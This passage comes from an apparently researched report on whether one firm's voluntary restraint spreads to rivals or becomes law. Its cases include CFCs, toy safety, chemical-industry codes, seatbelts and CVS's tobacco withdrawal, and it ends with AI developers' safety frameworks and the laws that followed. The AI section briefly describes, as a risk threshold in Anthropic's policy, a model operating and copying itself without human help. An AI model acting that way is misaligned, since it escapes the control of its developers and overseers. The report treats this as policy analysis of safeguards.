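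The law probably still served the public well. The worldwide phase-down it matches should avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. The law limits HFCs without requiring anyone to buy HFOs, so a supermarket can comply by switching to carbon dioxide. Chemours's lobbying mattered more for the separate decisions about which replacements to allow. One drawback of favouring HFOs is that some break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which accumulates in water and is very hard to remove.

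### Mattel and the toy safety law

Mattel had no record of self-restraint before it supported regulation. In the summer of 2007 it recalled more than two million toys because their paint contained too much lead, which American law had restricted for decades. It then promised to test every production run before the toys reached shops. In September the largest American toy makers asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory.

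The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008 set strict limits on lead in any part of a children's product, restricted several chemicals used to soften plastic, and required manufacturers to have their products tested by an approved laboratory. A company could use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that the laboratory was protected from management pressure and would keep children at least as safe as an outside one would. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, could therefore test its own products, while manufacturers without a laboratory had to pay for outside testing.

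Testing a toy design costs about the same however many copies a company sells. If the tests cost $1,000, they add $10 to each toy for a workshop that makes 100, and a fifth of a cent for a company that makes 500,000. Craft workers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to seek relief. The CPSC repeatedly postponed enforcement of much of the testing, and in 2011 Congress excused very small producers from some of the outside tests. Producers qualified if they had sales of no more than $1 million a year and made no more than 7,500 units of the product.

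The law cost small makers more per toy, but that is probably not why Mattel supported it. As discussed earlier, a fixed cost helps a large firm only if it drives rivals out, and workshops selling wooden trains took few customers from Mattel. Hasbro, which did compete with Mattel, could spread the cost of testing over almost as many toys. Mattel had more to gain from persuading parents that toys were safe again. Historians of the tobacco law can read the tobacco company's files, but no similar collection of Mattel's papers is available to settle the question.

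American toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011. Some of that fall would have happened without the law, because large companies had already tightened their testing and 2008 was an unusually bad year. The law probably still made children safer, but the amendment Congress passed three years later suggests it could have achieved most of the benefit with less burden on small makers.

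### Does the motive matter?

A company can support a good law for selfish reasons. Vince Willmore of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Higgins that the tobacco bill might strengthen Philip Morris, but said that what mattered was shrinking "the total market for tobacco products". Under Yandle's theory, moral campaigners may need a commercial ally to get any law passed. If the choice is between a law that enriches one company and no law, the company's motive doesn't affect whether the public should want the law.

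Legislators usually have more than those two options, however, and a company's motive affects which one it promotes. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) objects less to FDA regulation than to the terms that Philip Morris and health groups agreed on. The law exempted existing products and menthol, and it gave the industry non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Health groups had accepted the basic terms when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and Glantz and colleagues argue that the groups should have demanded more after the 2008 election.

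Whether the law could have been stricter depends on how many votes Philip Morris's support added. The Senate passed the bill by 79 votes to 17, well above the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. That margin suggests a stricter bill could also have passed, unless many senators voted for this one only because Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, had agreed to it.

A useful test is whether the company would accept a version of the rule that protects the public at least as well but benefits the company less. Philip Morris could have supported reviewing old cigarettes by the same standard as new ones. Chemours could have asked the EPA to judge every coolant by its warming effect and safety, including those it didn't sell. Mattel could have supported cheaper tests for small workshops from the start. The changes a company's lobbyists sought in a bill reveal much more than its support for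 the whole bill, which is why the Philip Morris memos and the Chemours letter are so valuable.

By this test, Philip Morris was self-serving in early 2000, when it threatened to kill a bill over its legal protection. Its position in 2009 was more mixed, because it accepted marketing limits and warnings it had once opposed. Chemours fails the test on natural refrigerants, although it defended a climate rule in court. There is too little evidence to judge Mattel.

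The test can be unfair to a company that honestly believes its own method is best. Engineers who have spent years on a coolant know its advantages well and may overrate the dangers of the alternatives. Regulators can reduce the problem by specifying the result they want and letting firms choose how to reach it, as in the German approach that Braithwaite and Drahos describe. A company then gains less from persuading officials that only its own product will work.

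## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes and the threat of regulation

To learn how firms behave on average, rather than in a few famous cases, researchers have followed hundreds that joined voluntary programmes. These firms signed a shared code or a government pledge, which is different from copying a leader. But if firms often fail to practise the restraint they promise, counting a leader's followers will exaggerate the leader's influence.

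Most of these studies use the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic emissions that American factories have had to report since 1987. This requirement applies to firms inside and outside the programmes, so researchers don't have to rely on the programmes' own publicity.

### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careless companies' accidents hurt careful ones too. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

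The code contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. The code required them to keep reducing waste, but they could comply by using less office paper. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the association's power to punish members, and it had never expelled one for breaking the code.

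King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of the companies were members, but they owned about a third of the factories. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a factory of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

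Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and in the simpler comparison they improved more slowly. A second test, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no clear effect in either direction. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a real effect.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it.

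They attribute the members' poor results mainly to free riding. A heavy polluter has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like the other members. After joining, it may face less pressure and do less to cut its pollution.

They contrast this with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which was backed by a government regulator. The industry's institute twice gave the regulator its own findings on a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

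### Correcting for which companies join

A simple comparison of members and non-members will make the programme look worse than it is if the companies that join have unusual difficulty cutting pollution, and better if they were going to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants. If, for example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes membership worthwhile for Dow, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Researchers can use plants like the one in Louisiana to estimate the effect of membership, provided that improvements in New Jersey don't also make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

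Their working paper covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. Their final estimate, from a larger sample, was an increase of about 16 percent in toxicity-weighted pollution due to membership.

The same researchers found that the programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, which would be a fall of only about 15 percent from the same starting point, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A benefit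 is plausible because an explosion costs a plant's owner far more than routine emissions do, which gives companies their own reasons to follow good advice on preventing one.

### After outside audits became compulsory

The industry answered its critics by changing the programme. In 2002 its representatives said they had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the programme required all members to hire independent auditors, with first audits due by the end of 2007. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

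Later studies found little sign that the audits worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants, inside and outside the programme, before and after the change, and found no clear average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either. The data in both studies end in 2010, so they could have missed slower changes. An early draft of the emissions study, under the same title (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), found hints of an improvement in 2009 and 2010.

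The audits may have failed because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, while the programme still set no emission limit. A company could pass with a well-documented system and modest goals.

The audits followed the model of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues report that the two most systematic earlier studies of ISO 14001 found larger pollution cuts at certified plants than at uncertified ones. But plants choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already be keen to improve. Responsible Care required audits of all its members, so it is a better test of the effect of auditing.

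The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reports in *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) that its members' sulphur oxide emissions relative to output have fallen 39 percent since 2017. Without a comparison with similar non-members, such a figure can't show that the programme caused the improvement.

### The EPA's 33/50 programme

Governments also run voluntary programmes. In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. It measured progress from 1988, so the total included cuts made before the programme existed. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Companies faced no penalty for refusing, dropping out or missing a target.

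The EPA reported that it had reached the 50 percent goal a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, releases fell by 59 percent among companies that joined and by 43 percent among those that did not (Innes and Sam, 2008, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*). Even if the programme explained the whole gap, most of the members' reduction would probably have happened without it.

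Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and modelled the decision to join separately from its effects. They concluded that joining did reduce pollution, and that regulators rewarded members with less scrutiny, although the EPA had said publicly that members would get no relief from normal enforcement. Companies that expected less scrutiny were more likely to join. Innes and Sam found no evidence that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers. If they are right, the programme worked partly because the government already had inspectors whom companies wanted to avoid.

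Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, dispute the programme's effect on pollution. Among 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined the programme, they compared those that made their own commitment with those that did not. Releases fell in both groups, and the commitment made no detectable difference. This comparison would miss any reduction that a company made equally at all its plants after joining.

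Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about 33/50, partly because they treat the general downward trend in emissions differently. An early study found that the programme had a substantial effect, but a later one argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for the trend. Vidovic and colleagues, whose review runs to 2013, describe similar disagreement about American voluntary programmes in general. Much of the evidence they review comes from the 1990s and from programmes that have since ended or changed.

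### Tests of regulatory threat

If firms restrain themselves to forestall a law, they should do so more where a law is more likely. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction of their model, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that higher membership led firms to release less toxic pollution.

Membership in conservation groups is an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation, because members also complain to factories, support lawsuits and vote for stricter enforcement of existing laws. Any of these could reduce pollution even if no new law were likely. The study also used statewide totals, which can't show which companies responded.

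Studies of individual companies give mixed support. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. But Vidovic and Khanna cite a study of individual facilities that found the opposite, perhaps because companies in such states have more critics watching them and fear being accused of greenwashing. A company can also join a programme because of regulatory pressure without reducing its pollution.

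Responsible Care did not prevent regulation. Laws and government rules covered 13 percent of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues. Bhopal could have prompted both the code and the rules, so the percentages don't show that one led to the other. The growth of regulation also complicates comparisons between members and non-members, because the two groups have less reason to differ once the law requires most of the code from everyone.

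### Patents on CFC substitutes

A binding rule can also change what firms invent. In the usual account of the ozone treaty, governments could agree to limit CFCs because substitutes already existed. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading substitutes, including HFC-134a.

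The comparison group was 28 industrial air pollutants that were unrelated to ozone and whose counts had followed similar trends before 1987. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute gained about 21 more patents a year than would be expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent over the earlier average of 5.4. The percentage increase in articles was even larger.

These estimates are probably too high, because many patents mention several of the substitutes and the method counts those patents more than once. In another analysis, Dugoua counted each patent once and compared the substitutes as a group with a weighted blend of the other chemicals. By this method, patents rose by about 135 percent and articles by about 177 percent.

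Patent applications rose gradually over several years after governments signed the treaty in September 1987. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, as DuPont's competitors suspected it of doing, they should have rushed to patent them immediately, before rivals could. DuPont and Allied did apply within weeks for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. But most of their patents on substitutes came from applications made after 1989.

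Chemists had known of substitute molecules for decades before the rule, and companies already made one of them, HCFC-22, on a large scale. But for most uses, companies still had to find cheap ways to make the substitutes, test their toxicity and adapt equipment to them, and they did most of that work after the treaty. Patents on these molecules had stayed rare through the late 1970s, so the aerosol withdrawals and the American ban seem to have done little to produce replacements for refrigeration.

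The study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of DuPont's example. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs and the Ozone Trends Panel's report came six months after the treaty, and patents increased after all three. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of the stricter limits that governments adopted in 1990 and 1992.

The range of companies patenting substitutes suggests that the treaty mattered more than DuPont's departure. Of the 566 firms that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43 percent of the patents. The treaty limited production by every major producer and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave newcomers a much better reason to expect a market than DuPont's departure alone would have.

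### Averages and the dominant firm

An average over many companies can hide one company's large effect on the total. Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and one produces 40 percent of the pollution. If that company halves its emissions and the others change nothing, the 100 companies' reductions average 0.5 percent, but total pollution falls by 20 percent.

Comparing members with non-members can also miss a leader's influence. If a dominant firm's example persuades both groups to improve together, the comparison will show no effect. The faster progress of non-members after 1990 could partly reflect such influence, though it could equally reflect new laws. DuPont has no close equivalent to compare it with, so researchers still have to judge its influence from dates and documents.

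The averages are more informative about the rivals. King and Lenox point out that a company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it may gain from restraint even if others free ride. Smaller rivals have less to gain, and the Responsible Care results show that signing a code may change little when companies are not penalised for ignoring it. Even when a dominant firm is sincere, its rivals can adopt its language without changing much of what they do.

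## Failed attempts, survivorship bias and the conditions that remain

SC Johnson's aerosols and Volvo's seatbelt are famous partly because laws followed them. A company that restrains itself but isn't copied seldom becomes a case study. Lessons from the famous cases therefore risk survivorship bias, the error of learning only from successes because people have forgotten the failures.

### A worked example

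Suppose 100 firms restrain themselves and 10 of their practices become standards. Suppose also that nine of those 10 firms had a cheap substitute for what they gave up. A historian who studied only the successes would conclude that a cheap substitute was nearly essential.

Whether that is right depends on the 90 failures.

| Failures that had a cheap substitute | Success rate with a substitute | Success rate without one |
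|---|---|---|
| 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 60 of 90 | 9 of 69 (13%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |

If 81 of the failures also had a substitute, having one made no difference to a firm's chances. If only 60 did, firms with a substitute succeeded about four times as often as firms without one, although 87 percent of them still failed. The 10 successes are the same in both cases. The 3 percent success rate among firms without a substitute depends on a single firm, and one more success would roughly double it.

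### Which firms get studied

Research on corporate environmental policy leans towards successes. In *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, Rome (2019) criticises the "boosterism of the management literature" on companies that went beyond what the law required, which he says overwhelmingly stresses the chance to profit. He calls one study of DuPont, a doctoral thesis by the son of a former chief executive, largely uncritical. Rome finds that cutting waste saved DuPont billions of dollars, but that the greener products meant to drive its growth disappointed Wall Street.

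The choice of episode matters as much as the choice of company. DuPont is a standard example of restraint because of its decision on CFCs, yet it emitted PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, for six decades. Shapira and Zingales (2026) reviewed thousands of internal documents disclosed in litigation and describe how lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation all failed to deter the company. DuPont's character is therefore a poor explanation for that decision, and the market and politics of CFCs probably explain more.

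### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Ford tried to sell safety three years before Volvo introduced its three-point belt, despite a discouraging precedent. Nash, a smaller carmaker, installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US road safety agency.

Ford's engineers had studied crashes since 1951. In one test they matched 81 crashed cars with seat belts to 81 similar cars without them, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent. Robert McNamara, the vice-president who championed the project, told sceptical colleagues that the government would soon act if the industry did not.

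Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub and a mirror less likely to shatter dangerously. Seatbelts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional. Ford sold them at cost, for $25 together or $16 for the padding alone. It raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that for safety. Time reported that Benson Ford invited the rest of the industry to join a safety sales campaign, but that not every carmaker was willing.

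This was a modest sacrifice. Ford decided against fitting five belts in every car, which by Ronan's figures would have cost it more than $37.5 million.

Chevrolet, General Motors' main brand, pulled ahead in sales that winter. In late January 1956 Ford's management ordered less emphasis on safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. According to the enthusiast site Curbside Classic, Henry Ford II remarked, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's museum note *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

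The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford's share of new car registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. GM had restyled its Chevrolets that year and Ford had barely changed its cars, so Ford might have expected to lose share. About 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding and between 11 and 14 percent ordered belts. McNamara told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly had to supply 1,000 a day.

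By the same figures, at least six buyers in seven went without a belt, though the shortage may explain some of that. The safety campaign probably did Ford no harm, but a steady market share doesn't prove that it helped, since nobody knows how Ford would have done without it.

Ford's rivals responded quickly at first. Chrysler had announced optional belts in April 1955, before the campaign. GM's engineers had publicly doubted that belts were useful, but the company was offering them by late autumn. Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's claim that GM executives pressed Ford to drop the campaign. The claim is plausible, since GM had refused to help pay for crash research that Ford and Chrysler funded, but Ronan relies heavily on Nader for it.

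Ronan believes that Ford's retreat delayed action on car safety by almost a decade and led to 200,000 deaths. That number is far too high because it is based on the assumption that seat belts would have halved road deaths from the start. Most cars on the road had no belts then, and even in 1978 fewer than one in five American motorists wore the belt provided.

### CVS and tobacco

CVS, one of the largest American drugstore chains, stopped selling tobacco on 3 September 2014. It gave up about $2 billion in annual sales, according to *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?* (Wahba, 2019). The company could afford the loss because its revenue was well over $100 billion a year and it was becoming a health-care business. The managed-care journal AJMC reports that CVS's earnings still rose, thanks to Caremark, its subsidiary that manages prescription benefits for insurers.

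Other retailers had stopped selling cigarettes before CVS did. Most independent pharmacies had stopped by the 1990s, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Your Drug Store and Cancer Center*. In 1996, Target became the first large retail chain to stop, according to Truth Initiative's *Who sells cigarettes?*, and CVS, the next national chain, followed 18 years later.

The best-known estimate of the effect on smoking comes from *Impact of CVS pharmacy's discontinuance of tobacco sales on cigarette purchasing (2012-2014)* (Polinski, Howell et al., 2017), which CVS's chief medical officer co-wrote. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 percent more likely to stop buying them for at least six months than households that had bought only elsewhere. The margin of error was wide, from 6 to 81 percent. The paper also compared 13 states where CVS had a large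 market share with three that had no CVS stores. Purchases fell by an extra 0.14 packs per smoker per month, or about three cigarettes, in the CVS states. With only three states for comparison, some other difference between the states could account for a change that small.

A later study, *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), linked the locations of CVS stores to a national telephone survey. It found that smokers in counties with many CVS stores made more attempts to quit, according to the summary in *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies* (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026). Many such attempts fail, however. Most smokers could also buy their usual brand nearby, since pharmacies sold less than 4 percent of American cigarettes and petrol stations sold 48 percent, according to market research in The Verge's *Smoke break*.

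CVS's main competitors did not follow it in dropping tobacco. Truth Initiative (2019) found that 79 percent of American pharmacies still sold tobacco in 2015. Walgreens tried tobacco-free stores in Gainesville, Florida, in 2018 (The Washington Times, 2018). In 2021, its chief executive said it was reviewing cigarette sales (NACS, *Walgreens Rethinks Tobacco Sales*, 2021). But in January 2026, 73 percent of its Californian pharmacies still held tobacco licences. Walgreens's new private-equity owner has also brought back e-cigarettes, which the chain had dropped in 2019.

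Wahba's explanation is that Walgreens and Rite Aid badly needed the customers cigarettes brought in, because their sales outside the pharmacy were falling. Both chains did raise their minimum age for tobacco sales to 21 in 2019, but this was soon after the FDA had criticised them for selling cigarettes to minors. The FDA probably influenced them more than CVS's example did.

CVS may have tried to push rival pharmacies harder to stop selling tobacco. In October 2014 it reportedly planned to have Caremark charge some patients up to $15 more for prescriptions filled at pharmacies that sold tobacco, according to The Verge's *CVS reportedly plans to punish pharmacies that still sell tobacco* (2014). That would have raised rivals' costs without any law. The following July CVS left the US Chamber of Commerce over the Chamber's position on tobacco, much as BP had left the Global Climate Coalition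 (Los Angeles Times' *CVS leaving U.S. Chamber of Commerce in tobacco tiff* (2015)).

Laws against selling tobacco in pharmacies spread further than voluntary imitation of CVS. San Francisco had banned such sales in 2008, six years before CVS acted. Massachusetts adopted a statewide ban in 2018, New York in 2020 and Maine in 2025, and more than 250 municipalities have adopted their own. Supporters of a similar bill in California cited the fall in cigarette sales after CVS's decision, so the company gave campaigners evidence even if it did not start the movement.

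The analysis of AB 957 by the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development (2025) does not list CVS among the bill's supporters, although the ban would have applied to Walgreens. A single list is only weak evidence that CVS was indifferent to the bill. The bill's author asked to cancel a hearing set for June 2026, and it did not take place (CalMatters' *AB 957* (2025)).

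### Seven conditions compared

The table compares ten attempts on seven conditions that might explain why some spread. It leaves out Philip Morris, Mattel and the HFC producers, which sought laws without first giving up a profitable practice. "Regulatory threat" means a threat that existed when the leader moved. "Leader gains" means a rule would burden rivals more than the leader, and "rivals in reach" means a rule could cover the large competitors.

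| Case | Result | Substitute to sell | Dominant leader | Low cost to users | Visible compliance | Regulatory threat | Leader gains | Rivals in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC Johnson, CFC sprays, 1975 | National ban | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DuPont, CFC production, 1988 | Treaty phase-out | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo, three-point belt, 1959 | Laws | Not needed | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
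| B&Q, timber, 1991 | Private standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Unilever, fish, 1996 | Private standard | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| BP, climate position, 1997 | Mainly words | Not needed | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Ford, safety package, 1956 | Abandoned | Not needed | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| CVS, tobacco, 2014 | Laws in three states | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
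| Volvo, speed cap, 2019 | One imitator | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| BP, oil output, 2020 | Reversed | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Every leader stood to gain from a rule, so the prospect of gain cannot explain why only some got one. This is partly true by definition, because a firm that already follows a practice will usually find it easier to comply than its rivals will. A stricter test would be whether the rule left the leader richer than it was before it restrained itself, but company records seldom show this.

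How easily outsiders could check compliance does not distinguish the successes from the failures either. Anyone could see that CVS had no cigarettes or that BP was still pumping oil. But visibility may affect what spreads. With timber, fish and BP's early climate policy, outsiders had to rely on labels or company figures, and rivals found it easier to adopt the language than the practice.

A leader can succeed without dominating its market. SC Johnson was only the fifth-largest American aerosol maker, and Volvo was small by world standards. CVS's restraint put little burden on its customers, who could buy their cigarettes elsewhere, but it still did not become a standard. A rule could have covered the large rivals in all three cases that ended in national or international rules, but also in three of the four cases at the bottom of the table, which means this condition is not enough either.

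Two conditions fit the results better: an available substitute and a threat of regulation. CVS, BP in 2020 and Volvo with its speed cap all gave up something some customers wanted and had nothing comparable to sell instead. SC Johnson had a substitute, DuPont was developing several, and the three-point belt did not replace anything customers wanted to keep.

Regulatory threat was strong in both CFC cases and weak or absent in the four cases at the bottom of the table. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the threat helps one company's restraint become a standard, because a law that is already likely is more likely to pass whatever any company does. Volvo's seat belt also became a legal requirement, although no such rule was expected in 1959.

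Ford's entries are almost identical to those for Volvo's belt, and both companies were promoting seatbelts in the same decade, yet Ford's campaign collapsed. The most likely explanation, which the seven conditions don't cover, is that Volvo fitted its belt as standard and kept doing so for years, while Ford made belts optional and stopped promoting them within months. Volvo's years of fitting belts as standard eventually produced the accident data that regulators used.

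Whether Ford's campaign counts as a failure also depends on when it is judged. It had clearly failed in 1960, but by 1968 federal law required seat belts in new cars, and a generous historian could have called Ford a pioneer. The bans on tobacco in pharmacies could likewise make CVS look more successful in ten years.

### What ten cases can prove

Coincidence is a serious problem with so few cases. Three cases ended in national or international rules, and four others are at the bottom of the table. If an irrelevant condition held in three of these seven, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that those three were the successes. With seven independent conditions of that kind, the chance that at least one would match the successes exactly is about 18 percent. No condition in the table matches them exactly.

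The entries are also judgements made by people who already know how each case ended, and who may call a threat credible because a law followed. Several conditions also tend to occur together. A company with a good substitute is more likely to want a rule, and regulators are more likely to threaten one if they know a substitute exists.

SC Johnson and Volvo are enough to show that a leader need not be dominant. But showing that a substitute is essential would require a fair sample of failures, however many successes there were, and this report doesn't have one. Ford and CVS are famous companies whose attempts attracted historians and public-health researchers, whereas a small manufacturer that dropped a harmful product and lost its customers would probably have left no record.

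Researchers could reduce survivorship bias by choosing cases before they know the results. They might list every voluntary withdrawal announced in an industry's trade press in a given year, record the conditions at the time, and check ten or twenty years later which withdrawals rivals had copied or legislators had made mandatory.

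## AI safety frameworks that rivals copied and legislators required

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

While OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy in August, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and in September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in full. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid service. Several leading developers later did the same with their models, but selling access is also how they earn money. No law on staged release followed.

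Publishing a safety framework spread much further, and it did become law.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covered the risk of catastrophes, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. It sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 2 model might give information about biological weapons that was too unreliable to be useful. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to operate and copy itself without human help.

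Each level required its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

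The promise required little of Anthropic at first. The company assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of its model, Claude. It would have to make a sacrifice only if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic itself would judge whether that had happened, a weakness the policy shared with DuPont's 1975 pledge on CFCs.

The policy changed how Anthropic acted. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It had the safeguards ready, so it did not have to pause.

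### How the frameworks multiplied

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. It rated each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical, taking safeguards into account. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. If one of its models approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause the work or take extra precautions.

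Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Six of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published theirs that February.

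The promise to stop therefore spread too, at least on paper. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared 12 companies' frameworks and listed conditions for halting development or release as a common element. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody outside could make it stop. Companies did not even report consistently. Google, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on it.

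### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" and must give it to the EU's AI Office. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves. However, the Act's timetable would allow the European Commission to impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

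California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them. It must also publish a report by the time it releases each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

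SB 53 does not specify when a developer must stop. If a company writes a promise to pause into its framework, the law requires the company to keep that promise. But the company can remove the promise, and only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

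Legislators in both states had tried to go further. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the governor's amendments removed it.

Anthropic's lobbying on these bills was cautious. In July 2024 it asked California to greatly narrow the state's power to enforce SB 1047 before any harm had occurred. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly required what Anthropic and its main rivals already did, so the law was unlikely to raise rivals' costs by much.

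| Document | Date | Publish a framework | Stop if safeguards fall short | Government can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's first framework | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind's first framework | May 2024 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Sent to regulators | By the company's own criteria | Through the AI Act |
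| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
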